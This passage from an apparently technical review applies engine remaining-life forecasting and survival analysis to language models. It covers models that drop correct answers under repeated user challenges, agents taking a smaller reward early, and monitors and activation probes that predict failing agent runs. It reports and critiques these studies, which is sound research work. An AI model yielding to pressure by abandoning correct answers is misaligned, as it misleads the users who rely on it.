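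A newer NASA dataset, N-CMAPSS, is more realistic because it uses flight profiles recorded on real aircraft and, as *CruiseBench* (2026) explains, simulates whole flights instead of giving one set of readings per flight. The engine wear is still simulated. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (Srinivasan, Andresen and colleagues, 2026) uses three N-CMAPSS subsets to compare a Weibull model that knows only an engine's age with a neural network that reads its sensors. It also combines the two models by multiplying their probabilities for each possible failure time and dividing by a baseline that assumes a constant hazard. The table shows the root-mean-square errors in cycles.

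| Subset | Age only | Sensors only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS01 | 7.02 | 8.69 | 6.12 |
| DS03 | 9.24 | 8.03 | 7.34 |
| DS04 | 9.26 | 17.33 | 9.24 |

Age alone predicted failure better than the sensors did in two of the three subsets. In DS04, adding sensor data reduced the error by only 0.02 cycles, though it narrowed the range of the forecast. Engineers therefore need to compare a sensor-based method with a simple count of use before crediting the sensors with its accuracy.

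On DS01, the sensors contributed most near failure. Early on, when there was little wear to detect, the network's predictions were very uncertain and the combined forecast stayed close to the age-only one. As failure approached, the network's predictions improved and the combined forecast moved toward them. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that simulated engines may wear out more regularly than real ones, whose records also contain repairs, missing data and sensor drift. More regular wear would particularly favor the age-only model.

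### Five conditions for a useful forecast

Forecasts of remaining life work well when five conditions hold.

1. Damage accumulates. A crack that grows a little on each flight leaves evidence of how far it has to go. A bird that flies into a sound engine does not.
2. An indicator tracks the damage. Its trend also has to be strong relative to its noise, as the threshold model shows.
3. Engineers know the threshold at which the machine fails, or have agreed on one.
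4. Comparable units have run to failure. Salinas-Camus and colleagues trained three methods on FD001 and tested them on engines from FD003, some of which had a fan fault that was absent from the training data. Errors rose by 137%, 148% and 355%. The methods read only one sensor, which made them less accurate overall, but the increases show how much a forecast can depend on having seen the same type of failure before.
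5. The future load is known. Roemer and colleagues recommend extrapolating a trend only when the machine will carry loads similar to those it carried in the past. An aircraft that moves from long flights to short ones takes off more often per hour, so a trend measured in hours would no longer apply.

FD001 meets all five by design. NASA simulated 100 similar engines with progressive wear under constant operating conditions, running each until it met a defined failure criterion. An error of 11 cycles is therefore a result from nearly ideal circumstances.

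### Doubts within the field

The first condition often does not hold. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines examined how the failure rates of aircraft components changed with age. Only 6% of the components reached an age at which failures rose sharply. Another 5% showed a gradual rise with no clear wear-out age, a pattern that Nowlan and Heap considered typical of turbine engines. The other 89% showed no such rise. The most common pattern, found in 68% of the components, was a high failure rate when new, followed by a roughly constant one.

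Replacing most of these components at a fixed age would do little good, and could do harm by putting in new parts that are more likely to fail. But the finding does not rule out forecasts based on condition, because a part can begin to crack at any age and still show measurable signs before it breaks. Nowlan and Heap recommended inspecting parts for such signs, which is useful if the signs last long enough for someone to act.

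Engineers often do not predict an engine's remaining life. *Rethinking System Health Management* (Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives an example of a system that normally loses 5% of its original health per step, but has a 20% chance at each step of losing 10% instead. A forecast made at the start predicts 20 steps of life if it ignores this chance and 16.7 if it includes it. Once a quarter of the system's health remains, the two forecasts differ by less than one step, but only about five steps are left. If a step is a second, that is enough time for an emergency shutdown but not for a repair, and a simple sensor alarm would work as well. If a step is a year, the same forecast could be very useful. Balaban and colleagues suggest that predicting a bridge's failure three years ahead, to within a year, would still be worthwhile.

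Engineers can't wait decades for enough long-lived machines to fail, so they often use *accelerated ageing*, exposing parts to unusual heat, voltage or load to make them fail sooner. Balaban and colleagues argue that these tests are informative only if the parts deteriorate as they would in normal use and engineers can convert time in the test to time in service. In experiments on overheated capacitors, for instance, researchers predicted when those capacitors would fail but didn't relate the results to capacitors at ordinary temperatures.

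A forecasting model can also become obsolete when engineers eliminate the failure it predicts. Once they understand a failure well enough to predict it, they may find it cheaper and safer to redesign the part. The redesigned part then fails in some other way, and the old model and records are little help in predicting it. Engineers have to study the new failure, and may eliminate that one too.

Balaban and colleagues criticize the fifth condition most strongly. They claim that forecasting remaining life is not meaningful for a machine that someone is actively controlling, because its life depends on decisions no one has made yet. Their example is a lunar rover that has 1,100 watt-hours in its battery and has to take one of two routes to its next charging point.

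- The left route needs 1,200 watt-hours if the ground is difficult, which has a probability of 0.4, and 600 if it is not. The expected use is 840.
- The right route lets the rover see the ground ahead before it commits. If the ground is difficult, which has a probability of 0.5, the rover can take a detour and use 1,000 in total. Otherwise it uses 600. The expected use is 800.

If a forecast assumes the rover will choose at random whether to take the detour, it estimates 875 watt-hours for the right route, which makes the left route look better. But if the ground turns out to be difficult on both sides, the rover on the left route runs out of power 100 watt-hours short of the charging point, whereas on the right route it would have arrived with 100 watt-hours to spare.

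The example shows that a forecast can be wrong because it misjudges how an operator will respond to new information. Engineers can still make a meaningful forecast by stating which plan they are assuming and calculating the remaining life under that plan. But if the operator changes the plan because of the forecast, the predicted failure may never occur, and engineers will not be able to tell from the record whether the forecast was correct.

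## Survival models of when a model gives way under pressure

Survival models are the easiest of engineers' failure-forecasting methods to apply to a chatbot, because they need only a record of when each past case failed or, if it hadn't failed, how long it was observed. Researchers have used them to study AI models that abandon a correct answer when a user keeps objecting, and AI models that take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one.

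### Hazard, survival curves and censoring

Suppose the router firm tests its bot in six conversations. In each one, a tester demands a refund every turn for up to five turns.

| Conversation | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A | The bot promised a refund at turn 2 | Failure at turn 2 |
| B | The connection dropped after turn 2, with no promise | Censored at turn 2 |
| C | The bot promised a refund at turn 3 | Failure at turn 3 |
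| D | The bot promised a refund at turn 4 | Failure at turn 4 |
| E | No promise by turn 5, when the test ended | Censored at turn 5 |
| F | No promise by turn 5, when the test ended | Censored at turn 5 |

A case is *censored* when observation stops before any failure. The firm knows that B lasted at least two turns, but not whether the bot would have given in later. If the firm drops B, it ignores the two turns it observed and finds that two of five conversations survived, or 40%. Counting B as a survivor raises the figure to three of six, or 50%, but assumes that the bot would not have given in later.

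The *Kaplan–Meier* method uses each conversation for as long as the firm watched it. The hazard *h* at each turn is the number of failures divided by the number of conversations still at risk. The survival curve multiplies the chances of getting through each turn so far:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

| Turn | Still at risk | Failures | Hazard | Survival after this turn |
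|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 42% |

B counts among the six at turn 2 and drops out afterwards. The method assumes that censored conversations would have continued like the others, which is reasonable if the connection dropped. If B had ended because a real customer left after the bot kept refusing, the bot was probably firmer in that conversation than in the rest, and 42% would be too pessimistic.

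Censoring is hardest to avoid when failures are rare. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many responses a model generates from one prompt before one is unsafe. If each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, a tester who samples 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of seeing no unsafe ones. They therefore use survival analysis to estimate a lower bound on the number of responses. An operator could use this bound to set usage limits or to give risky prompts stronger checks. They also note that the chance of failure changes when an attacker keeps revising the prompt, so an estimate that assumes a constant rate no longer works.

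### Eight hostile follow-ups

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) models how long language models keep a correct answer under this kind of pressure. Its data come from MT-Consistency, a benchmark of 700 multiple-choice questions introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers a question, a scripted user challenges the answer up to eight times. The eight possible messages include "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim to be an expert, an appeal to what most people think, and a false agreement that includes a wrong answer. The user repeats a single message in one version of the benchmark and sends all eight in random order in the other.

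Li and colleagues analyzed 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct. They count the first round in which the model abandons that answer as the failure, and they censor the conversation at round 8 if the model keeps its answer for all eight rounds. Each question has one correct choice, so there is little room for dispute about whether a model has failed.

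*Firm or Fickle?* had used a simpler measure, the average round at which a model first changed its answer. Unlike survival analysis, an average requires assigning a round to conversations in which the model never changed its answer. The paper assigns them round 9 in its formula but −1 in the accompanying text.

### Three measures of drift

Li and colleagues looked for warning signs in the user's messages. They converted each message to an embedding and measured the distance between two embeddings as one minus their cosine similarity, so that identical messages are at distance 0. They calculated three quantities at each turn:

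- *Prompt-to-prompt drift* is the distance between the user's latest message and the one before it.
- *Context-to-prompt drift* is the distance between the latest message and the whole conversation before it.
- *Cumulative drift* is the sum of all the prompt-to-prompt drift so far. After jumps of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, it is 1.3.

"Drift" here refers to changes in the user's messages, whereas persona drift refers to changes in the model. The user's messages come from a fixed list of eight, so prompt-to-prompt drift largely reflects which two scripted messages are adjacent. A big jump between messages might raise the risk because the change is abrupt, or because the new message is one of the more persuasive ones. In *Firm or Fickle?*, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the user repeated one message and fell more when the messages varied, which is consistent with both explanations.

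The survival models also received the length of the message, the subject and difficulty of the question, and the name of the language model.

### Two ways to model the timing

A *Cox model* starts from a baseline hazard *h*₀(*t*) that can take any shape over time, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the measurements *x*:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …).

Each exp(β) is a *hazard ratio*, the factor by which the hazard grows when that measurement rises by one unit. A Cox model assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning the ratio is the same at every turn. With a ratio of 1.5, a one-unit rise increases a baseline hazard of 10% at turn 2 to 15%, and one of 20% at turn 6 to 30%.

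An *accelerated failure time* (AFT) model works on the time to failure *T* itself:

log *T* = μ + σε,

where μ depends on the measurements, ε is random and σ sets how much it matters. Because the equation is in logarithms, a change in μ multiplies the time. A feature that halves the time to failure would bring a typical failure forward from turn 6 to turn 3.

In the Cox model, the hazard ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift was about 1.2 for Gemini 2.5, 2.3 for GPT-OSS 120B, 2.8 for Qwen 3, 3.2 for Llama 4 and 4.6 for GPT-4o. The ratios ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 for context-to-prompt drift and from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for cumulative drift, so conversations that had accumulated more drift were less likely to fail at the next turn.

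A statistical test showed that the effect of prompt-to-prompt drift changed over the conversation, which violates the proportional-hazards assumption. Li and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer AFT models, and the one they selected through tuning uses the Weibull distribution. But as *Continuous time hazards and survival analysis with Bambi* explains, a Weibull model can be written as either an AFT or a proportional-hazards model, so it makes the same assumption. If it predicts better than the Cox model, the violated assumption can't be the reason. The inputs may be, because the Cox model used the drift at each turn and the AFT models used summaries of each conversation.

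### How well the models predicted

Li and colleagues held back a fifth of the conversations for testing and scored the survival models with the *C-index*, which resembles the AUROC but measures how well a model predicts the order of failures. The C-index is the share of conversation pairs, among those where we know which failed first, in which the survival model gave the earlier failure the higher risk. The best AFT models scored 0.874, the Cox models 0.861 and 0.868, and a random forest adapted to survival data 0.845.

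Much of this score might come from differences between the language models. In *Firm or Fickle?*, GPT-4o first changed its answer at round 6.8 on average and Gemini 1.5 Flash at round 3.9, so the model's name alone would be enough to put many pairs in the right order. With the simulated engines, a model given only an engine's age sometimes predicted failure better than one given its sensor readings. Li and colleagues don't report results for a survival model without any drift measures, which would be the equivalent check here.

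The summaries in the AFT models raise a more serious doubt. If a summary of cumulative drift covers only the turns up to the failure, its size roughly reveals how long the conversation lasted, which is what the model is meant to predict. A conversation that fails at turn 3 has two jumps in its total, while one that lasts eight turns has seven. If the summary instead covers all eight scripted messages, it doesn't reveal the timing, but it includes messages that a live monitor would not have seen yet. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendices state which turns the summaries cover, so a live monitor might rank conversations less well than 0.874 suggests.

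The predicted probabilities were also weaker than the ranking. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The main AFT model scored 0.267 at round 4, slightly worse than that. The AFT models' average of about 0.18 was better than the Cox models' average of 0.34 over the eight rounds, but the Cox models did much worse than always predicting 50%.

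At round 8, the main AFT model's score dropped to 0.027, and another AFT model scored 0.000. Li and colleagues interpret the late improvement as a sign that AFT models capture how conversations deteriorate. But a score of zero requires predicting every outcome correctly and with complete certainty, which is hard to believe from measurements this simple. Summaries that leak the timing could produce such a score, and so could the handling of censoring. If the calculation leaves out the survivors at round 8 because they are censored there, only failures remain, and a model can score zero by predicting that every conversation has failed.

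### Does accumulated drift protect a model?

Li and colleagues call cumulative drift "protective" and suggest that a model adapts after withstanding several shifts. An obvious objection is that longer conversations accumulate more drift, since a running sum can only grow. Comparing the final totals would therefore make drift look protective even if it had no effect.

The Cox model mostly avoids this problem. At each turn it compares only conversations that have lasted that long, so all of them have had the same number of messages. But they may still differ in how well the model has learned the answer. A model that has kept its answer through several abrupt changes has probably learned it well, and would be less likely to give way next time even if it had not adapted. And when each message appears only once, a conversation that has already used the most provocative messages has only milder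 ones left.

The drift measures overlap too. A jump in the latest message raises prompt-to-prompt drift and cumulative drift by the same amount, so, ignoring context-to-prompt drift, its full effect on the hazard is the product of their two hazard ratios. For Gemini, the product is at most about 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8), so a jump would slightly lower the hazard. For GPT-4o, it could be from 0.9 to 3.7. These calculations assume that both measures entered the model in their original units. Li and colleagues describe abrupt shifts as "catastrophic", but their ratios for these shifts were estimated with cumulative drift held fixed, and in a real conversation it rises with every jump.

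Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues describe the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift. Its median survival is 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group, which contradicts the claim that cumulative drift is protective. The running-sum effect can't explain this, because it would put the longest conversations in the top quarter. The groups may be mislabeled. The paper's table gives a different high-risk median for each survival model, from 4.1 to 4.6 rounds, whereas groups based on cumulative drift alone would have the same observed median whichever model was used. Li and colleagues probably grouped the conversations by each model's predicted risk.

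So cumulative drift is associated with lower risk, but there is no good evidence yet that drift causes the lower risk. An experiment could test this by sending a model the same four messages in different orders, some with much larger jumps between messages than others, and then sending the same fifth message in every conversation.

### The monitor and the base rate

Li and colleagues also turned a small AFT model into a monitor that estimates the risk at each turn. They tested it on 140 conversations, about 63% of which failed, and compared it with a simple threshold.

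| | Alarms in failing conversations | Alarms in surviving conversations |
|---|---|---|
| AFT monitor | 76% | 19% |
| Simple threshold | 62% | 32% |

The median warning came two turns before the model gave way, which is a fairly long lead in a conversation of at most eight rounds. But the sample is small. The false-alarm rate of 19% represents about ten false alarms in about 52 surviving conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%. It is also unclear where the figure of 140 conversations comes from. It is a fifth of the 700 questions, but nine models answered each question, so a fifth of all the conversations should be several times larger.

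Most of the monitor's alarms were correct, partly because most of the conversations failed. An operator's customers are seldom as hostile as the users in these conversations, so fewer of their conversations would probably fail. The next table applies the same alarm rates to 10,000 conversations and varies only how many of them fail.

| | 63% fail | 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failing conversations | 6,300 | 100 |
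| Correct alarms (76%) | 4,788 | 76 |
| Surviving conversations | 3,700 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (19%) | 703 | 1,881 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 87% | 4% |

At a failure rate of 1%, staff would review about 25 flagged conversations for each one that was going to fail. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 19% to below 0.8% without the monitor missing any more failures.

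The alarm rates would probably change in ordinary use, and it is hard to say whether they would rise or fall. Customers who don't insult the bot or claim to be experts might set off fewer alarms. But a customer who finishes setting up a router and then asks about returns has a good reason to change the subject abruptly, and a monitor based on such changes might flag the conversation.

As with reminders and restored instructions, a simple fix may make the alarm unnecessary. *Firm or Fickle?* estimates the model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities and adds that number to the conversation history, so the model can consider it when the user objects. Accuracy averaged 75% over the eight rounds with this method, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without it. Because the method is applied to every conversation, it doesn't require a warning that the model is about to give way.

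### Taking the smaller reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies survival analysis to a much larger set of runs, in which agents face a much simpler choice. The researchers adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or eats the marshmallow. Eating it earns one point and ends the run, while waiting until the end earns two. The researchers varied the character the agent played, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models.

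Agents ate early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6% of the total, though the paper gives the rate as 17.6%. About 6.2% of agents ate at the first step. Among those that waited, the average hazard over the remaining 19 steps was only 0.6% to 0.7% per step. An agent's chance of lasting to the end therefore rose from about 83% at the start to about 89% after it got through the first step. Most aircraft components in Nowlan and Heap's study also had their highest failure rate when they were new.

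The models differed widely, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, almost level hazard throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, while the hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked once early and again late. A rule such as "check the agent more often as the run goes on" would suit only some of them.

The assigned character had the largest effect. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at a given step by 8.65, compared with playing an adult, and playing a senior multiplied them by 5.6. If an adult character has a 1% chance of eating at each step, a child character has about an 8% chance. Over 20 steps, 82% of the adults would hold out, compared with only 19% of the children. Seeing what other agents did had no measurable effect on the chance of eating, and requiring agents to question themselves raised the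 odds by 10%.

An operator would know the model and its character before the first step, so this is useful for forecasting how many runs will end early, but less useful for warning about a particular run. The researchers analyzed the reasoning that agents wrote just before they ate. Early on, 43% of these passages cited impulse or craving. In the last six steps, only 16% did, while 20% cited fatigue, up from earlier. But the researchers analyzed only runs in which the agent ate. Agents that kept waiting may have written about cravings just as often, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The passages also come from the same step as the failure, so they don't provide a warning even one step ahead.

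It is also debatable whether eating the marshmallow is a failure. The rules allow it, and an agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions well. Bogdanov and colleagues present the game as a controlled stress test and acknowledge that it does not represent real deployments.

### Forecasting a score instead of a failure

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) borrows the language of reliability engineering more directly. The proposed method combines 20 signals from a group of working agents, such as response times, error retries and the consistency of their outputs, into a "Trust Margin" from 0 to 100. Engineers who monitor machines call this kind of score a health indicator. The method then forecasts the score eight hours ahead.

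The data come from six agent profiles on one platform over 15 days. Liu counts 380,227 predictions, but only two episodes of degradation occurred, which is too few to establish how often the system warns of degradation.

The best method's forecasts were off by 1.2 points on average and got the direction of change right 76.8% of the time. However, the score fell in 76.8% of the eight-hour periods, so always predicting a fall would have been right equally often. Liu also reports that 99.65% of predictions came within 10 points of the actual score. The score only ranged from 53.8 to 93.0, and a forecast of "no change" might have come nearly as close.

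About three quarters of the predictions were too optimistic, which Liu defends as a way to avoid alarming staff unnecessarily. Engine forecasts are scored on the opposite principle, that optimistic errors are worse. A larger problem is that Liu forecasts the Trust Margin score rather than failures. An operator would need to know the score at which the agents' work becomes unacceptable, and two episodes are far too few to determine that.

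### How far remaining-life methods transfer

Survival curves describe groups of cases, so they work for language models with little change. Engineers can also predict how long a single engine will last, but predicting how long a single conversation will go before the model gives way is much harder. The five conditions that favor engine forecasts hold only partly for language models.

A model's weights don't wear out as an engine does, so any damage has to build up in the context or in stored notes. This happens when an agent's context is compacted repeatedly, with more standing rules missing from its summaries each time. But persona drift in coding sessions appeared early and then leveled off, and the marshmallow agents were at greatest risk before any damage could accumulate.

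An operator can clear the context by starting a new session. This makes a forecast less necessary, but it also complicates the data used to build one. If staff reset a conversation at turn 20, it is censored there, because no one can observe when it would have failed. If they reset the conversations that look worst, the remaining ones will be less likely to fail than average, and a survival curve will make the bot seem safer than it is.

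Few indicators track a model's condition. Li and colleagues' drift measures describe the user's messages, which engineers would call load, not wear. The projection onto the Assistant Axis describes the model, but it explains only a modest part of the variation in harm. Confidence is another possible indicator. *Firm or Fickle?* found that GPT-4o's confidence in its correct answers declined along with its accuracy, but it compared the two in the same rounds and didn't test whether confidence fell first. If a single message can turn a firm answer into a wrong one, there may be no decline to measure. The threshold-crossing model would then have nothing to extrapolate, and an operator could only estimate the hazard.

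What counts as failure is clear for a multiple-choice question but disputed for most other behavior. Each definition of when failure begins would give a different hazard curve.

Records of past failures are easier to collect for language models than for engines. NASA had to simulate its engines, but a firm can run thousands of conversations to failure overnight on the same weights its customers use. These records go out of date when the model changes. The hazard ratios for prompt-to-prompt drift differed almost fourfold between models, so a firm that switches models should expect to collect its data again. Li, Miao and colleagues re-ran their benchmark on newer models in January and May 2026.

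Testing a model with a hostile script is also a form of accelerated ageing. It makes failures common enough to study, but none of these studies shows how many ordinary turns correspond to one hostile round.

In a conversation, the future load is whatever the user writes next. The benchmark scripts these messages, but a real customer can change the subject, calm down or leave. The firm can still make a forecast by assuming how the customer will behave, as engineers assume a particular flight plan. In the six test conversations, the estimated probability that the bot had not promised a refund was 62.5% after turn 3 and 42% after turn 5. So if a customer has demanded a refund at every turn and the bot has not promised one by the end of turn 3, there is about a 67% chance (0.42/0.625) that it will not promise one during two more such demands. Six conversations are too few to rely on, but with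 several hundred the firm could decide after how many demands to transfer the customer to a member of staff.

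## Predicting that an agent's run will fail

Researchers have better data on failed agent runs than on failed conversations, because a run usually ends in clear success or failure. A coding agent's changes either pass the tests or fail, and a shopping agent buys either the right item or a wrong one. Benchmarks have produced tens of thousands of recorded runs with known outcomes, so researchers can check whether the early steps of a run predict its outcome. If they do, an operator could stop a failing run, call in a person or start again before paying for the remaining steps.

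### PrefixGuard and the warning horizon

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on runs from four benchmarks, which together contain about 62,000 runs by 39 language models. WebArena tests agents on websites, τ²-Bench on customer service, TerminalBench on command-line work and SkillsBench on a mix of tasks. After each step, the monitor reads the agent's action and its result, updates a running summary, and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next *H* steps, where *H* is the *warning horizon*.

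The monitor learns only from whether each run succeeded or failed. With a horizon of 3, only steps 17 to 20 of a failed 20-step run count as examples of danger. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 steps do. Every step of a successful run counts as safe. Huang and colleagues then set the alarm threshold on separate successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The table compares the shortest and longest horizons. The share of the run left is an average over all failing runs, and those without an alarm count as zero.

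| Benchmark | Horizon | Failing runs with an alarm | Share of the run left at the alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 66% | 40% | 9% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | Over 99% | 17% | 12% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 88% | 55% | 11% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 70% | 56% | 10% |
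| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 22% | 10% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 88% | 62% | 11% |

A longer horizon gives much earlier alarms, but on three of the four benchmarks it catches fewer failures. It is harder to learn because it labels every step of a failed run as dangerous, including early steps that may look the same in successful runs. On WebArena, the fourth benchmark, both measures improved, though from a low level.

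A method's usefulness depends on how early it warns of failures as well as how many it catches. An older method that flags unusual patterns of activity caught every failing run on three of the benchmarks, but its alarms came with only 4% to 8% of the run left on average, so an operator could save almost nothing by acting on them.

These lead times are measured to the end of the run, which may be well after the failure began. In one τ²-Bench run, a customer's phone couldn't send picture messages because it was set to an old type of network. The agent repeated several repairs without ever changing that setting, and handed the problem over unsolved at step 20. PrefixGuard raised its first alarm at step 13, seven steps before the end, but the agent was arguably already failing by then. The agent could still have changed the setting at that point, as an agent did in a successful run of the same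 task.

Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, although in different runs. A monitor could learn which tasks usually fail and raise an alarm as soon as one of them begins. Its lead times would then be long even if the run itself showed no sign of trouble. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

### Predicting failure from the first round

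PrefixGuard uses only the record of a run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signals in the agent's activations. They ran three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, an agent makes an item by following recipes, and in WebShop it buys a product that matches a request. They recorded 800 runs of each model in each environment. At the end of each action, a linear probe estimated the probability that the run would fail. The researchers tested each probe on tasks not in its training data.

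In TextCraft, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after a single action. A monitor that used only easily computed signs of behavior, such as the number of error messages and the average probability of the agent's tokens, was barely better than chance in the first round. It became informative only around the third or fourth round, when more than a third of the runs had already ended. The probes also needed more rounds in WebShop. Their AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third, and for Llama-3.2-3B it stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

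Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs automatically, with a check in each of the first six rounds. Because wrong stops add up over repeated checks, the researchers set the six thresholds together so that about 90% of successful runs would pass every check.

This reduced the tokens the agents generated by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and environment. The best single check saved 3% to 40%. When the researchers raised their target for keeping successful runs to 97%, savings fell to between 7% and 32%. Guaranteeing a target of 99% with 95% confidence would take about 299 successful runs, as in Gao's calculation.

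### Agents that change direction

Runs in these two environments last at most 20 rounds. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs, in which agents searched the web to answer difficult research questions and could make up to 80 tool calls. They tested five models on three benchmarks. At every step, the agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated four other measures of uncertainty from its token probabilities.

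At the end of a run, the agent's last confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the five signals averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help. If an operator had raised an alarm at the halfway point whenever confidence was below 90, the alarm would have been right 64% of the time. But 62% of all runs failed, so random alarms would have been right almost as often.

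Li and colleagues attribute much of this to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search and tries another. In their example, the agent has to identify someone who was a headmaster between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70 |
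| 2 | Repeated the search in slightly different words | 65 |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60 |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55 |
| 5 | Opened a page about Francis L. Bartels | 85 |
| 6 | Looked up Nobel laureates from his school | 90 |
| 7 | Confirmed Bartels as the answer | 95 |

Confidence was lowest at step 4, when the agent made the search that led to the answer. An alarm set to go off below 60 would have interrupted the run there. The early scores were for lines of search that the agent later dropped, so they did little to predict whether it would succeed.

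Such switches are common. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. The researchers counted only explicit statements such as "let me try a different approach", so the true number is higher. Confidence was almost unrelated to the final result in the five steps before the last switch, but moderately related to it five steps after the switch. This pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions. But the last switch can't be identified until the run ends, and the steps after it are also closer to the end, when confidence becomes more informative anyway.

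Early signals were stronger in command-line tasks, where an agent's commands change files and it can't abandon an approach as easily. Agents switched approaches about a quarter as often there as on BrowseComp, and halfway through a run the AUROC of their confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model. Another model reading the record can also predict failure better than the agent's own confidence does. In a small test on BrowseComp, GLM-5.1 checked runs by GLM-4.7 for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence.

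An operator can use the final confidence score to decide whether to try again, although it comes too late to be a warning. Li and colleagues compared two published methods. One pauses the agent to reflect whenever its confidence drops during a run. The other lets the run finish and, if the final confidence is low, restarts it and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested, on all three benchmarks.

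### Hard tasks and failing runs

These studies evaluated their monitors on runs from a mix of tasks. A monitor can do well on such a mix by giving higher failure scores to harder tasks, even if it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a monitor's apparent skill could come from differences in task difficulty.

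They begin with two programming tasks from the web framework Django. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that uses no information from the run could give every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failing runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs for the AUROC, with ties counting as half.

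| Failing run | Successful run | Pairs | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC is 90/100, or 0.900, overall, but 0.500 within each task because all the scores there are tied. The predictor would help decide which task to attempt, but not which attempt to stop.

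In a large benchmark, the AUROC is even less sensitive to differences between attempts at the same task. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task, then

overall AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC across tasks).

*w* is 18% in the Django example, but it was never more than 0.07% in the benchmark data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. With *w* that small, a monitor that went from chance to perfect ranking within every task would raise its overall AUROC by less than 0.0004 if its ranking across tasks stayed the same.

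The researchers therefore calculated the AUROC within tasks directly, using about 164,000 recorded runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The table shows results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models. The monitor in the first four rows used features of the run so far, such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions.

| Predictor | AUROC, all tasks mixed | AUROC within tasks |
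|---|---|---|
| Monitor after 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of the same model on the same task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Other groups' monitors did no better early in a run. The researchers rebuilt one from its published description, and it matched its reported accuracy on complete runs but scored 0.51 within tasks after one turn. Another scored up to 0.72 on mixed tasks before the agent had done anything, but 0.49 to 0.52 within tasks after the first step. Probes on the activations of two larger models averaged 0.51. Overall, early monitors scored about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

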